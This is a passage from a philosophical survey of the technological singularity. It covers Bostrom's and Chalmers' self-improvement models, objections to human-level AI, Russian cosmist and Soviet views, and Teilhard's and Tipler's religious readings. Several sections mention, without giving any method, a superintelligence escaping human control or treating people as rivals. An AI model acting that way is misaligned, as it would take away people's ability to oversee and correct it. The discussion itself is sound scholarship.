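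The numbers above also depend on intelligence being one quantity with a sensible scale. Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need this assumption. It needs only some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. If other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, tend to rise with it, they will explode too. The explosion might be uneven. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that scientific ability would rise with programming ability than that happiness would.

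### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaced the chain of generations with a rate:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence. O is "optimization power", the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", how hard the system is to improve. The effort can come from the developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. When the system supplies more than half of the effort, it has reached what Bostrom calls the "crossover".

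If the system does all the work of improving itself, then O = I. In that case, if recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is only linear. A self-improving machine may therefore improve quite slowly.

Bostrom's best-known illustration takes the opposite case, in which recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Before the crossover, the developers and the outside world supply a constant effort c, so

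dI/dt = c / (1/I) = cI

and intelligence doubles every 18 months, which is roughly the historical pace of computing. At the crossover the system adds an effort equal to its own intelligence:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The system then supplies half the effort, so I = c. Integrating from that moment gives the time needed to reach n times the crossover level:

t = 18 × [1 − log₂(1 + 1/n)] months

| Intelligence, relative to the crossover | Months after the crossover |
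|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 |
| 10 times | 15.5 |
| 100 times | 17.7 |
| infinite | 18 |

The system's intelligence goes from its level at the crossover to infinity in the time that one more ordinary doubling would have taken. But the infinity comes from the assumption that the system gets easier to improve as it gets more intelligent. If its recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it, stayed constant, the same feedback would not produce a singularity.

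Bostrom said that the equations were only illustrations and that physical limits would intervene. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to a critical review of Bostrom's book, stresses these caveats. It finds Chalmers's version, which is in terms of programming ability, more plausible than Bostrom's single number. Bostrom claimed that feedback after the crossover tends to make progress faster than it would otherwise be. He thought the transition to superintelligence was more likely to take minutes or days, or months or years, than decades, but he did not rule out decades.

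His equation also has no term for delay. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds one, the "generation time" that a system needs to produce its improved successor. If this is always six months, only twenty generations fit into ten years, and intelligence remains finite on every date, however large each improvement is. It could still grow faster than any exponential, for example if each generation squared the ability of the last. A true singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

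### Faster minds and more intelligent ones

One way to shrink it is to have the machines think faster. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined that the speed of computers doubles with every two years of research, and that human-level machines take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. (Yudkowsky later dropped this argument from hardware trends.)

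Faster machines are not necessarily more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a simulated world whose computer keeps getting faster. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, they notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. In noughts and crosses, a machine that finds the perfect move in a microsecond plays no better than one that needs a minute. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no feasible computer could work it out, so a faster machine does play better. Speed can therefore increase intelligence when a problem is too large to search completely and the program knows how to use the extra time.

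Hutter also uses chess to show that whether a program's ability appears to explode depends on the scale. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and a program's score rises steadily, so that its score at time t is t. There is no explosion on this scale. If the same program is scored by 1/(1 − t) instead, its score goes to infinity at t = 1, though it plays exactly the same games. Hutter thinks the first scale is more natural for chess. Intelligence also has an upper bound on his own general measure, which averages an agent's performance over every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. He doubts that humans are near that bound but can't rule it out.

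In practice, a large enough difference in speed might matter as much as one in intelligence. Chalmers describes a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years with hundreds of geniuses. MIRI calculates that a scientist who thought a million times faster than a human would do about 115 years' worth of thinking in an hour. But if the next discovery needed a new particle accelerator, the scientist would spend most of that time waiting for it to be built.

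### Objections in principle

The argument assumes that human-level AI is possible. Of the 26 commentators in 2012, about seven rejected the singularity outright, and Chalmers thought only three of them engaged with his premises in detail. The best-known arguments against the equivalence premise predate these commentaries.

In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't consist in following explicit rules, so programs that manipulate symbols by rules could never match it. Chalmers answered that AI doesn't have to work that way, because a network of simple units can learn a skill without anyone writing down the rules. Today's leading systems are networks of this kind. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, but his objection doesn't apply to machines in general.

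J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that a human mathematician is not a computer program. Gödel showed how to construct, in any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the formula, the formula would be false, and a consistent system can't prove such a falsehood. So the formula is unprovable, and therefore true. In the versions of the argument that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, a human mathematician can see that the formula is true but the system can't prove it, so the mathematician is not that system. The same reasoning applies to any other such system, and hence to any computer program.

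But unless the mathematician knows that the system is consistent, he knows only that the formula is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that nobody would know how to establish the consistency of a program as complicated as a human mind. Penrose also holds that the brain gets its insight from physical processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that if Penrose is right, engineers could build machines that use those processes too.

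Selmer Bringsjord argued in his commentary that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a higher computational class, and so can never create a superintelligence. Chalmers replied that if humans are in the same class as ordinary computers, that class includes everyone from a mouse to Einstein, so a machine could be far more intelligent than Einstein without being in a higher class.

The most ambitious recent argument comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that general intelligence requires dialogue, that no mathematical model can capture what people do in dialogue, and that programs can only implement mathematical models. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) extend the argument to everything that people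 and their surroundings do, and base it on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one history, followed for long enough, has the same average as all possible histories taken together. Many processes aren't ergodic. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chance. The average over all players rises 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together leave a player with 0.9 of the original money, so a typical player loses about 5% a round and eventually nearly everything.

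Landgrebe and Smith hold that all of human life is non-ergodic. A program learns from past data, and its good results are assured only if new cases come from the same distribution. In human affairs the distribution keeps changing, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

Success isn't guaranteed, but that doesn't make it impossible. People also learn from a past that differs from their future, without any guarantee of success. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, makes this point against the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first set out their full argument. Humans cope with hurricanes partly by using imperfect computer models. If such models are good enough for coping, machines don't need perfect ones, and if they aren't, humans don't cope either.

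Simon also distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another of its kind. Nobody can model a particular hurricane well enough to predict to the minute when it will reach land, but people can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that nobody could measure the state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a particular brain. That would be a serious problem for uploading a person, but building a machine with human-level intelligence doesn't require copying anyone. The computer scientist Rapaport (2023) adds in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that building such a machine is practically impossible with present mathematics.

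### Ability and consciousness

Landgrebe and Smith's thesis about dialogue concerns what machines can do, so the performance of actual machines is evidence for or against it. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 argument. Landgrebe and Smith reply that language models are only partial models, and that these models often score high on standard tests because the questions were in their training data. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and signs that several companies' models had memorized solutions to others. Memorized solutions inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowers them. Memorization also can't explain the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations mentioned earlier,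 because there was no solution to memorize.

Such proofs don't strictly refute Lucas and Penrose, since a machine that proves new theorems still has a Gödel formula it can't prove. But the proofs make that limit matter less, because a machine could have it and still outdo every mathematician on every problem mathematicians care about.

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen raised objections that are partly about what machines can do. Greenfield thinks that understanding and wisdom need consciousness, and Heylighen thinks that intelligence needs a body and a rich environment. Chalmers replies to Heylighen that engineers can give a machine a body and surroundings, and to Greenfield that "understanding" can replace "intelligence" throughout the argument. The reply to Greenfield works if a system's behavior is enough to show understanding, but not if understanding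 requires an inner experience that machines lack.

Other objections concern only what happens inside the machine. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook, and concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up stored replies, and denied that it would be intelligent. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) likewise deny that machines will ever have consciousness or a will. No proof or test score can settle these claims, because Searle and Block already assume that the system performs well.

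Chalmers thinks a machine with the same computational structure as a brain would be conscious, but his argument doesn't depend on this because he defines intelligence purely in terms of behaviour. A machine with no inner experience that designed better machines would still count as AI+, and its successors would change the world just as much as those of a conscious machine.

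## Russian cosmism and dialectical materialism

Chalmers argues that machines will become far more intelligent than people, but he does not assign them a task, whereas many Russian-language philosophers start with one. In Russian cosmism, a movement that began in the late nineteenth century, humanity has to transform itself and the cosmos, so a cosmist can welcome superintelligence as help with this task. Soviet Marxism added a theory of how matter comes to think. Mantatov and Tutubalin draw on both when they predict that superintelligence will be humanity's ally.

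### Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, believed that the living are in debt to the dead. Every generation receives life from its parents and then buries them, and Fedorov thought it immoral to accept progress that only later generations would enjoy. His "common task" was for all people to stop fighting and use science to bring every ancestor back to life. He meant this literally, and expected scientists to collect the scattered particles of the dead. As Ellen Martin explains in *Metaphysical Gap* (2023), this plan led to Fedorov's interest in space, because the Earth would not have room for everyone. He also expected science to control the weather, and suggested that armies use their explosives to make rain.

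Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a provincial schoolteacher who had met Fedorov as a young man, worked out in 1903 how much fuel a rocket needs to reach a given speed. He wanted people to settle the solar system and then the galaxy. He believed that every atom can feel, dimly in a stone and vividly in a brain. In his view, an atom hardly notices the ages it spends in dead matter, so its happiness depends on the living creatures it becomes part of. Tsiolkovsky concluded that advanced beings should fill the universe with their own kind and painlessly put an end to lower forms of life, which he thought mostly suffer.

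The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945) adopted the word "noosphere" from French colleagues, who had coined it, and used it for the layer of the Earth shaped by thought. Agapova, Dyuzhikov and Plotnikova (2026), in *The Specifics and Risks of Technological Singularity in a Digital Society*, distinguish two senses that Vernadsky gave the word. The first is a stage in the planet's history in which scientific thought has become a geological force comparable to volcanoes or drifting continents. The second is a state of civilization in which a united humanity consciously manages nature and society.

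Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky all expected people to take control of nature, but for different beneficiaries. Fedorov wanted to save every individual, including the dead. Tsiolkovsky cared about atoms and would have sacrificed whole species for the atoms' happiness. Vernadsky thought of humanity as a whole. A superintelligence could carry out one of these programmes and wreck another, so "cosmism" alone doesn't settle what a superintelligence should do.

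### Reflection as a property of all matter

The Soviet account of mind goes back to Lenin's *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* (1909), an attack on the followers of the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach. Abramyan's Soviet article *Lenin's Idea of Reflection as a Property of All Matter* reconstructs the dispute, in which Mach compared the materialist's world to a building. If the whole building is matter, sensation must either appear suddenly on some upper floor or already be in the foundations. A sudden appearance looks like a miracle, while sensation in the foundations means that stones feel, which Tsiolkovsky accepted but most materialists did not.

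Lenin rejected both options, holding that only highly organized matter has sensations but that all matter has a simpler property akin to sensation, which he called reflection. A thing reflects whatever leaves a mark on it. Wet sand keeps the shape of a foot, a plant bends towards the light, an animal feels heat, and a person forms a theory. Each higher level develops out of a lower one and differs from it in kind.

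Abramyan's article concedes that Lenin had no experiments to support this and offered it as the only reasonable assumption left once both of Mach's options are ruled out. Abramyan adds that materialism, unlike its rivals, is testable in principle, because scientists can search simple matter for a property that develops into sensation. But a failed search would not refute materialism, since the property might still turn up elsewhere. The theory also calls both a footprint in sand and a feeling "reflection" without explaining how matter that feels nothing, like sand, developed into matter that feels.

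In 1969 the Bulgarian philosopher Todor Pavlov could still call the theory the foundation of the Marxist account of knowledge, in *Topical Questions of Lenin's Theory of Reflection*. It lost its official standing with the Soviet Union, though philosophers still argue over it: Bryanik (2026) published an article under the title *Why Should Lenin's Dialectical Materialism Be Rehabilitated?*

The theory allows for thinking machines, because if mind is a developed form of a property that all matter has, then silicon has that property too. Some Soviet cyberneticians went further and identified information with reflection, as the philosopher Keti Chukhrov (2020) recounts in *The philosophical disability of reason*. Information would then be a property of all matter, and the science of information could arguably count as philosophy.

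### Three principles for a superintelligent civilization

Mantatov and Tutubalin ask what view of the world would suit a civilization with superintelligence, and propose three principles.

"Ontological substantialism" means that there is one objective reality that exists regardless of what anyone thinks or computes. No matter how much of life moves into simulations, a world will still exist outside the computers. Mantatov and Tutubalin consider an alternative, the digital physics of Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin, in which the universe itself computes. They worry that if reality is fundamentally thought or computation, nothing will remain distinctive about human beings.

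"Epistemological optimism" means that minds can know the world and change it. In the theory of reflection, knowledge reflects reality without copying it, because it also depends on signs, models and conventions. Mantatov and Tutubalin expect the conventional part to grow as computers do more of the work. Their opponents are the radical constructivists, who hold that people can know only a world of their own making.

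"Ethical rationalism" means that reason and morality belong together. The argument here relies on Nazaretyan, who objected to the usual picture of a hostile AI because it treats intellect and morality as separate, and who pointed out that Socrates and Confucius did not separate them.

Mantatov and Tutubalin add a change of viewpoint to these principles. People who put humanity at the centre ask what the singularity will do to them, and see mainly a threat. A "cosmocentric" philosopher instead asks what role human consciousness has in the universe, and sees an opportunity for intelligence to spread through the galaxy, as Kurzweil predicts, and for Tsiolkovsky's dream of a humanized cosmos to come true.

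Yet Mantatov and Tutubalin use a human measure, sustainable development. In 1987, a United Nations commission gave the best-known definition, development that meets present needs without compromising future generations' ability to meet theirs. Mantatov and Tutubalin extend this to an indefinitely long, and eventually infinite, existence of humanity in harmony with its planetary and cosmic surroundings. They use this measure to consider whether to allow or prevent machine superintelligence. They argue that a living system is stable only within the limits of what it understands, and that superintelligence would let humanity survive a wider range of changes by greatly extending what people can understand and do. They therefore favor building it, and predict that it will be humanity's "ally and conductor" in cosmic evolution.

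### Does the alliance follow?

Even if all three principles are true, the prediction depends on ethical rationalism, the only one that concerns how a machine mind would behave. Substantialism puts that mind in the same material world as people, but viruses share that world and still harm people. Optimism implies that the machine could learn a great deal, which would make it a more useful ally or a more dangerous enemy. Mantatov and Tutubalin do not rely on ethical rationalism consistently. They quote the roboticist Murray Shanahan, who urges people to think very carefully about which values to instil in a human-level AI, which would be less urgent if values came with intelligence.

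Even if intelligence brings morality, which is disputed, a perfectly moral superintelligence might not side with humanity. Cosmocentrism adds to this risk, because if the good of the cosmos comes first, human interests count only as part of it. Tsiolkovsky's ethics would give an advanced being a reason to replace humans with something happier. Mantatov and Tutubalin cite Friedrich Engels for the view that the universe naturally produces thinking beings, but Engels saw a guaranteed future only for mind, not for humanity. In a passage that Abramyan quotes, he wrote that matter will one day destroy its thinking mind on Earth and must produce it again somewhere else with the same "iron necessity".

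The Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979) reached an even starker conclusion in *Cosmology of the Spirit*, an essay written in the 1950s and published only after his death. He supposed that the universe slowly runs down and that thinking beings exist to restart it. At the end, they will deliberately set off an explosion that renews the universe and kills them. Fedotova's *Culture, Energy and the Evolution of the Universe* treats this as an early case of global evolutionism, which studies the cosmos, life and society as one process. Ilyenkov's premises, which are close to those of Mantatov and Tutubalin, are that there is one material substance, that mind is a necessary part of it, and that rational beings know their duty, which for him means dying.

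So the argument also depends on the premise that what is good for the cosmos always includes the survival of humanity. Mantatov and Tutubalin build this premise into their definition of sustainable development, which assumes that humanity and the cosmos can live in harmony, but they don't argue for it.

They also argue that people create superintelligence to expand their own possibilities, and can trust in what Hegel called the cunning of reason. In the lectures they cite, Hegel's examples include wind, water and the spring of a watch, which do human work by following their own nature. But a miller can use a stream because he understands it and it understands nothing, whereas a superintelligence would have a better understanding than the people using it.

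Mantatov and Tutubalin define the singularity as unpredictable. If a system is stable only within the limits of its understanding, a change that nobody can predict is outside those limits, so by their own standard the singularity should count as unsafe. Superintelligence might widen the limits later, but people have to rely on their present understanding when they decide whether to build it.

### The machine that already exists

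Mantatov and Tutubalin do see dangers. They ask whether technocratic "social machines" might win terrible victories before any superintelligence arrives, and they quote a 1966 article by Ilyenkov, Anatoly Arsenyev and Vasily Davydov. According to the article, a machine that pursues its own goals and treats people as raw material for its self-improvement has long existed in the form of the economy that Marx described in *Capital*.

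*Marx, the Infrastructure of Social Time and the Genesis of the "Iron Man"* (Nikitaev, 2013) discusses Marx's account of the factory machine as an "iron man" that first subordinates the worker and then replaces him. Competition extends this subordination to the whole economy. Even owners have to pursue growth, because a firm that doesn't reinvest its profits in better machinery loses to firms that do. Profits buy machines that bring in more profits, which is a feedback loop like Good's, except that people are parts of it.

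According to Timashov (2023), in *Gilbert Simondon and Evald Ilyenkov on Humanism and Technocracy*, Ilyenkov counted state bureaucracies and other hierarchies as machines, along with the market, and his attacks on capitalist technocrats were also aimed at Soviet practice. Dynkina (2024), in *The Technocratic Project of the Future and Its Critique by E. V. Ilyenkov*, quotes him on the science-fiction novels of Alexander Bogdanov, a Bolshevik whom Lenin had attacked along with Mach. Ilyenkov called them a utopia that "we" had carried out "in our own country".

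The economy has no mind, and its "goals" are only the direction in which competition pushes everyone. The argument therefore shows that people can lose control to something they made even if it isn't intelligent. But the comparison understates the risk from superintelligence, because an economy that uses people as workers and customers has to keep most of them alive, while a superintelligence might not need them.

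Ilyenkov sat on the Soviet Academy's council on cybernetics and wanted machines to take over mechanical work so that everyone could do creative work. He thought that nationalizing property was only a first step, and that people would remain parts of a machine until everyone had the education and working conditions to master the whole of modern culture. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, whom Timashov compares with him, objected that workers who own a machine without understanding it are still estranged from it. This objection applies especially to a superintelligence, which even a fully democratic owner might be unable to understand. Koryakin (2025), in *The Problem of the Essence of Computer Technology*, is closer to Ilyenkov and describes computers as a universal means of human self-development.

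Ilyenkov rejected the idea that a computer could replace the human mind. In 1962 he wrote a satire, *The Mystery of the Black Box*, about machines that keep improving themselves. One of them, a "thinking ear", learns to hear every sound on Earth. Space is silent, so the ear has nothing left to hear, but its program still requires it to improve. The machines solve such problems by setting up a Black Box in which contradictions disappear. In the end they cut off their inventor's head, because he thinks too much, and fit him with a memory unit.

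The satire has a serious argument behind it, that thinking develops through what people do together over generations, with their bodies, tools and language, and not in a brain alone. Chukhrov illustrates this with Alexander Suvorov, a deafblind man who earned a doctorate in psychology. When a student asked how his mind could have developed without working senses, he answered that he saw and heard through his friends and all humankind. Ilyenkov concluded that an artificial mind would require an entire civilization of machines, independent of the human one.

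Suvorov's case suggests otherwise, because he did not need a separate civilization of deafblind people and could join the existing one through touch. A machine might also develop by taking part in human culture, and today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Ilyenkov could reply that a system trained on accounts of human life has not lived one. That is a fair reason not to call the system a person, but it doesn't show that there are tasks the system will be unable to do.

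### A fork in the middle of the century

In the 1960s, the philosopher David Dubrovsky disputed Ilyenkov's view of the mind and put more weight on the individual brain. He held that consciousness is information that the brain carries, and that the same information can have different physical carriers, as a tune can be stored on paper or on a disc. A mind might therefore run on something other than a brain. This view made him a natural ally of Global Future 2045, a series of congresses that the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov launched in 2012 to promote artificial bodies and, eventually, immortality.

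Dubrovsky did not think success was assured. In a passage that Mantatov and Tutubalin quote from a Global Future 2045 volume, he wrote that civilization will reach a "singular boundary" by mid-century, followed by either the degradation and death of humanity or a new stage of social self-organization. He appealed to "numerous studies and mathematical models", but if he meant milestone series like Panov's, they don't give that date, as Korotayev pointed out. Vladimir Budanov, in the same volume, likened the noosphere to a quantum computer with individual minds as its basic units, or qubits. This comparison is not a theory unless someone can say which quantum operations the minds perform.

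Nazaretyan, another contributor, saw reason for guarded hope in the law of "techno-humanitarian balance". The more powerful a society's technology, the better its cultural restraints on violence and waste must be for it to survive. Societies that acquired new weapons or tools without new restraints tended to destroy themselves or their surroundings. He thought humanity could keep the balance even as it approaches the singularity.

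Nazaretyan's law fits awkwardly with the ethical rationalism that Mantatov and Tutubalin took from him. If restraint always came with intelligence, no society intelligent enough to make dangerous tools would have collapsed. The law is also less reassuring for a single global civilization than it was for many separate ones, because when one society failed, others carried on. If restraint falls behind technology everywhere at once, there may be nobody left to adapt. Nazaretyan's later advice was therefore practical. *Technological Singularity as an Attractor for the Evolution of Digital Society* (Dunaev, Dzhamanbalaeva and Kurganskaya, 2024) quotes him on the need to give young people a realistic view of the world so that they can steer civilization towards the better scenarios, though he thought none of these would be free of problems.

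### Defenders of the human

Vladimir Kutyryov, a philosopher from Nizhny Novgorod, thinks technological development has already gone wrong. In *The Last Kiss*, Kutyryov (2015) argues that people living through a great technological revolution are creating a world out of proportion to their own nature. He says the human being survives as a "tradition", like an old custom, whereas some French philosophers had announced its death. In his account, Nothing has replaced Being as the absolute in philosophy, while people are giving up nature and the human scale for virtual and constructed worlds in culture. Kutyryov called for an alliance with religion against unchecked technical reason.

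Mantatov and Tutubalin want philosophers to go beyond the human point of view, while Kutyryov thinks that abandoning it is the disaster. Mantatov and Tutubalin can answer with the argument of the biologist P. Z. Myers, whom they quote, that farming, cities and writing also transformed human life, yet people remained one species. Kutyryov's side can reply that people still ran the farms and the cities, whereas superintelligence would be the first invention that could run things without them.

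Martin attacks transhumanism for adopting the cosmists' hopes of immortality and a future in space but leaving out their moral thought. The cosmists put spiritual and moral transformation first, and based humanity's cosmic role on its responsibility for the universe. Martin argues that intelligence cannot replace this, because a highly intelligent person can be very cruel. In her view, consciousness makes someone a person, and it carries a conscience. She calls the separation of this human essence from life in a technical environment a "metaphysical gap", and argues that AI fills it and takes over the human role as people hand decisions to machines. She expects this to lead to a loss of meaning rather than the rule of a machine superintelligence.

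This is historically accurate about Fedorov, for whom resurrection was a duty before it was a technical project. It's less convincing for Tsiolkovsky, whose ethics allowed the planned elimination of inferior life. The American scholar Eugene Clay, whom Mantatov and Tutubalin cite, stresses how close religious cosmism is to English-language transhumanism. Martin's account of conscience also depends on her belief that God gave people consciousness, which a materialist won't share. Still, she identifies how Mantatov and Tutubalin depart from Fedorov. They keep the moral element but expect morality to arrive with the superintelligence, whereas Fedorov thought people had to improve themselves by their own effort.

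Kirilenko (2020), of Moscow State University, contrasts the technological singularity, as the final stage in the making of the posthuman, with the human being, whom he considers the real singularity in the sense of something unique and unrepeatable. He draws on the "singular anthropology" of the Moscow philosopher Fyodor Girenok. Martin, quoting Jacques Derrida, gives one reason to think that people are singular in this sense. Nobody can die in another person's place, so death makes each person irreplaceable, and only a mortal can be responsible. On that view, a mind with backup copies would no longer be irreplaceable, and so would lose what transhumanists hope to preserve.

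This is an objection to the idea that machines overtaking people would be a higher stage. It doesn't contradict any forecast, because machines could overtake people even if people are irreplaceable.

### Digital society and the noosphere

Two recent papers apply these themes to present-day technology. Agapova and colleagues see Vernadsky as a forerunner of the singularity but do not share his optimism. They warn that implants and other enhancements could divide society into the upgraded and the rest, that a self-improving superintelligence could escape control and treat people as rivals, and that people could lose their standing as agents as machines make more of their decisions. The last risk threatens the noosphere most directly, because in Vernadsky's version humanity consciously governs the planet. Agapova and colleagues call the singularity a mirror that shows both the boundless ambitions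 of modern people and their limits.

Dunaev and colleagues, who work in Kazakhstan, use "noosphere" in nearly the opposite sense from Vernadsky. They describe the singularity as the moment when the technosphere, the world of technical things, starts to organize and govern itself and so becomes a kind of noosphere. Unlike Vernadsky's noosphere, which people were in charge of, this one could function without them. They quote the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev's prophecy that machines would one day work perfectly on their own, and that the last people would turn into machines and then vanish as unnecessary.

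They call the singularity an "attractor", a term from the study of dynamic systems. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the bottom is the attractor. They note that the singularity is a strange attractor because it does not exist yet. It has an effect because people who believe it must come adapt technology and society to it in advance. This is closer to a self-fulfilling prophecy, which people can stop fulfilling, since the bottom of a bowl attracts marbles whatever anyone believes. Dunaev and colleagues agree that the outcome is not inevitable, and reject both the technocrats' hope of salvation and the technophobes' expectation of doom. Like Mantatov and Tutubalin, they recall Hölderlin's thought that rescue grows where the danger is, but they add that danger also comes from where people look for rescue.

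Their evidence from Kazakhstan concerns a more ordinary danger, the digital divide. A 2022 survey of the country's social structure found that the divide was becoming critical for some groups as education, training and dealings with the state moved online. People without devices, connections or skills lose opportunities and slide into poverty. One respondent said that pensioners who struggle with gadgets trust only what they see on television. In his idea of the noosphere, Vernadsky assumed a humanity that acts as one, but these people cannot yet take part in their own country's digital life.

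## Religious readings

Vernadsky took the word "noosphere" from French colleagues, including the Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955). Teilhard expected humanity to join into a single mind, and thought this would prepare the world for the return of Christ. For him and his successors, the coming transformation fulfils a religious hope. Other religious believers see the singularity as a false substitute for that hope, or fear that a thinking machine would undermine belief in the soul. Some critics call belief in the singularity a religion.

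### Teilhard's Omega Point

Teilhard started from what he called the law of complexity-consciousness, which holds that the more parts a thing has, and the more tightly they are organized, the more conscious it is, from atoms with a bare trace of mind up to human beings. *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin* (Birx, 2015) lists this law as one of Teilhard's four main ideas. The others are a spirit that pervades all matter, critical thresholds and the Omega Point. At a threshold, gradual change produces something new in kind, as when matter came alive or animals began to reflect.

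Teilhard thought humanity would reach the next threshold by convergence. Other successful groups of animals branch into separate species as they spread, but humans have filled a round planet and remained one species. Their growing numbers press them closer together, and trade, radio and computers connect them further. Teilhard compared people to molecules joining into a cell. He expected machines to form one network around the globe and to speed up their own growth. Once humanity thinks as a whole and is mature enough, he thought, it can leave matter behind and meet the Omega Point, the centre on which the universe converges.

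For Teilhard, the Omega Point is God, who already exists and draws the world together, so nobody will build it. He thought human maturity was necessary for Christ's return but couldn't bring it about alone. He also thought individuals stay distinct within the whole, because union through love doesn't dissolve them into it.

The philosopher Eric Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, argues that Teilhard was almost certainly the first to describe technical progress accelerating to a singularity. Henry Adams had described the acceleration earlier, but not the superintelligence. Steinhart fits Teilhard's stages into Kurzweil's six epochs, and they match closely up to the fifth, the merger with technology. In the sixth, Kurzweil's civilization spreads through space, which Teilhard thought was a dead end. On Steinhart's reading, Teilhard thought so because matter can support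 only a finite amount of thought, so intelligence must eventually do without it. Teilhard's vocabulary can also mislead modern readers, because his "Ultra-Human" is what people now call transhuman, and his "Trans-Human" is what they call posthuman.

Steinhart makes the theory more acceptable to secular readers by replacing consciousness with computation. This removes one weakness, because few people would call a cell conscious, but a cell does process information. The soul becomes the program that a body runs, and resurrection means running that program again on a network of infinitely powerful computers that underlies matter. But nobody has evidence that this network exists.

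The theologian Ilia Delio, whom the P2P Foundation quotes, objects that Teilhard wanted to deepen biological life, not to escape its limits through technology. That is hard to reconcile with his hope that people would soon control their own heredity, or with his call for "a nobly human form of eugenics". Delio is more convincing about Teilhard's goal, a union of love, because better genes or faster brains would not supply it.

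Teilhard was also sure of success. He ruled out every way he considered that humanity might end, including microbes, war and revolution, because of evolution's past record. This reasoning has the same flaw as the evolutionary argument for AI, since only a species that has survived can look back on its record. Steinhart accepts that the record supports at most a probability, and that Teilhard's certainty was a matter of faith. The Catholic Church silenced Teilhard for his unorthodox views, as Birx (1999) recounts in *The Phenomenon of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, and his main book was published only after his death.

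### Tipler's computer at the end of time

The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler recast the Omega Point as a cosmological theory in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), and Tipler developed it further in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). They assumed that the universe will stop expanding and collapse in a Big Crunch. In their account, life will have spread through about half of the universe by the time the collapse begins. The collapse will then supply more and more energy, which computers will use to run faster and faster.

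A simple formula shows how an infinite amount of thinking could fit into a finite time. Suppose the crunch comes at time T, and that the speed of the computers is inversely proportional to the time left:

speed = c / (T − t)

Adding up the steps from time 0 to time t gives

steps = c × ln[T / (T − t)]

which grows without limit as t approaches T. Every halving of the remaining time allows the same number of steps, about 0.69c, and there are infinitely many halvings. Minds running on these computers would never reach their last thought. (The curve for speed is the one Korotayev fitted to history's milestones, with the end of the universe in place of 2027.) With unlimited steps available, the computers could run every possible human program, including those of everyone who has died. Tipler regards this as the resurrection of the dead, and the final state as God.

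In 1998 two teams of astronomers observing distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Tipler's theory needs the universe to collapse, because the collapse would supply unlimited energy, and Steinhart concludes that the evidence appears to refute the theory. Tipler responded to the finding in *The Physics of Christianity* (2007), arguing that life will cause the collapse by annihilating matter in a way that cancels the acceleration. Nobody has observed this process. He had also argued that intelligence, once it exists, will never die out. His reason was that this principle is beautiful, and that physicists know beautiful principles are more likely to be true. Steinhart rightly calls that argument very weak.

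Steinhart tries to defend the resurrection without relying on the crunch. He argues that if any civilization in the universe becomes powerful enough, it will be able to simulate every lesser one. It will have a moral duty to do so and will fulfil it, raising the human dead even if humanity has long been extinct. Like Mantatov and Tutubalin's alliance, this argument assumes that great intelligence brings goodness. The method is also a problem, because the civilization recovers the dead by running all possible programs. These would include countless people who never lived, many of them in misery, and it's hard to see why anyone would have a duty to create them.

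### Believers who welcome the machines

Other religious supporters do not rely on special physics. Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, holds in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011) that the singularity is compatible with religious views, though not itself a religion. It fits unusually well with his own church's teaching that people can become like God.

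Christopher Benek, an American Presbyterian pastor, argued in 2015 that Christ's redemption is for all of creation, not only humans, so Christians should encourage any autonomous AI to take part in it. This reverses the usual story, in which a superintelligence saves humans. But his argument doesn't imply that a superintelligence would agree to take part.

### Idols and bodies

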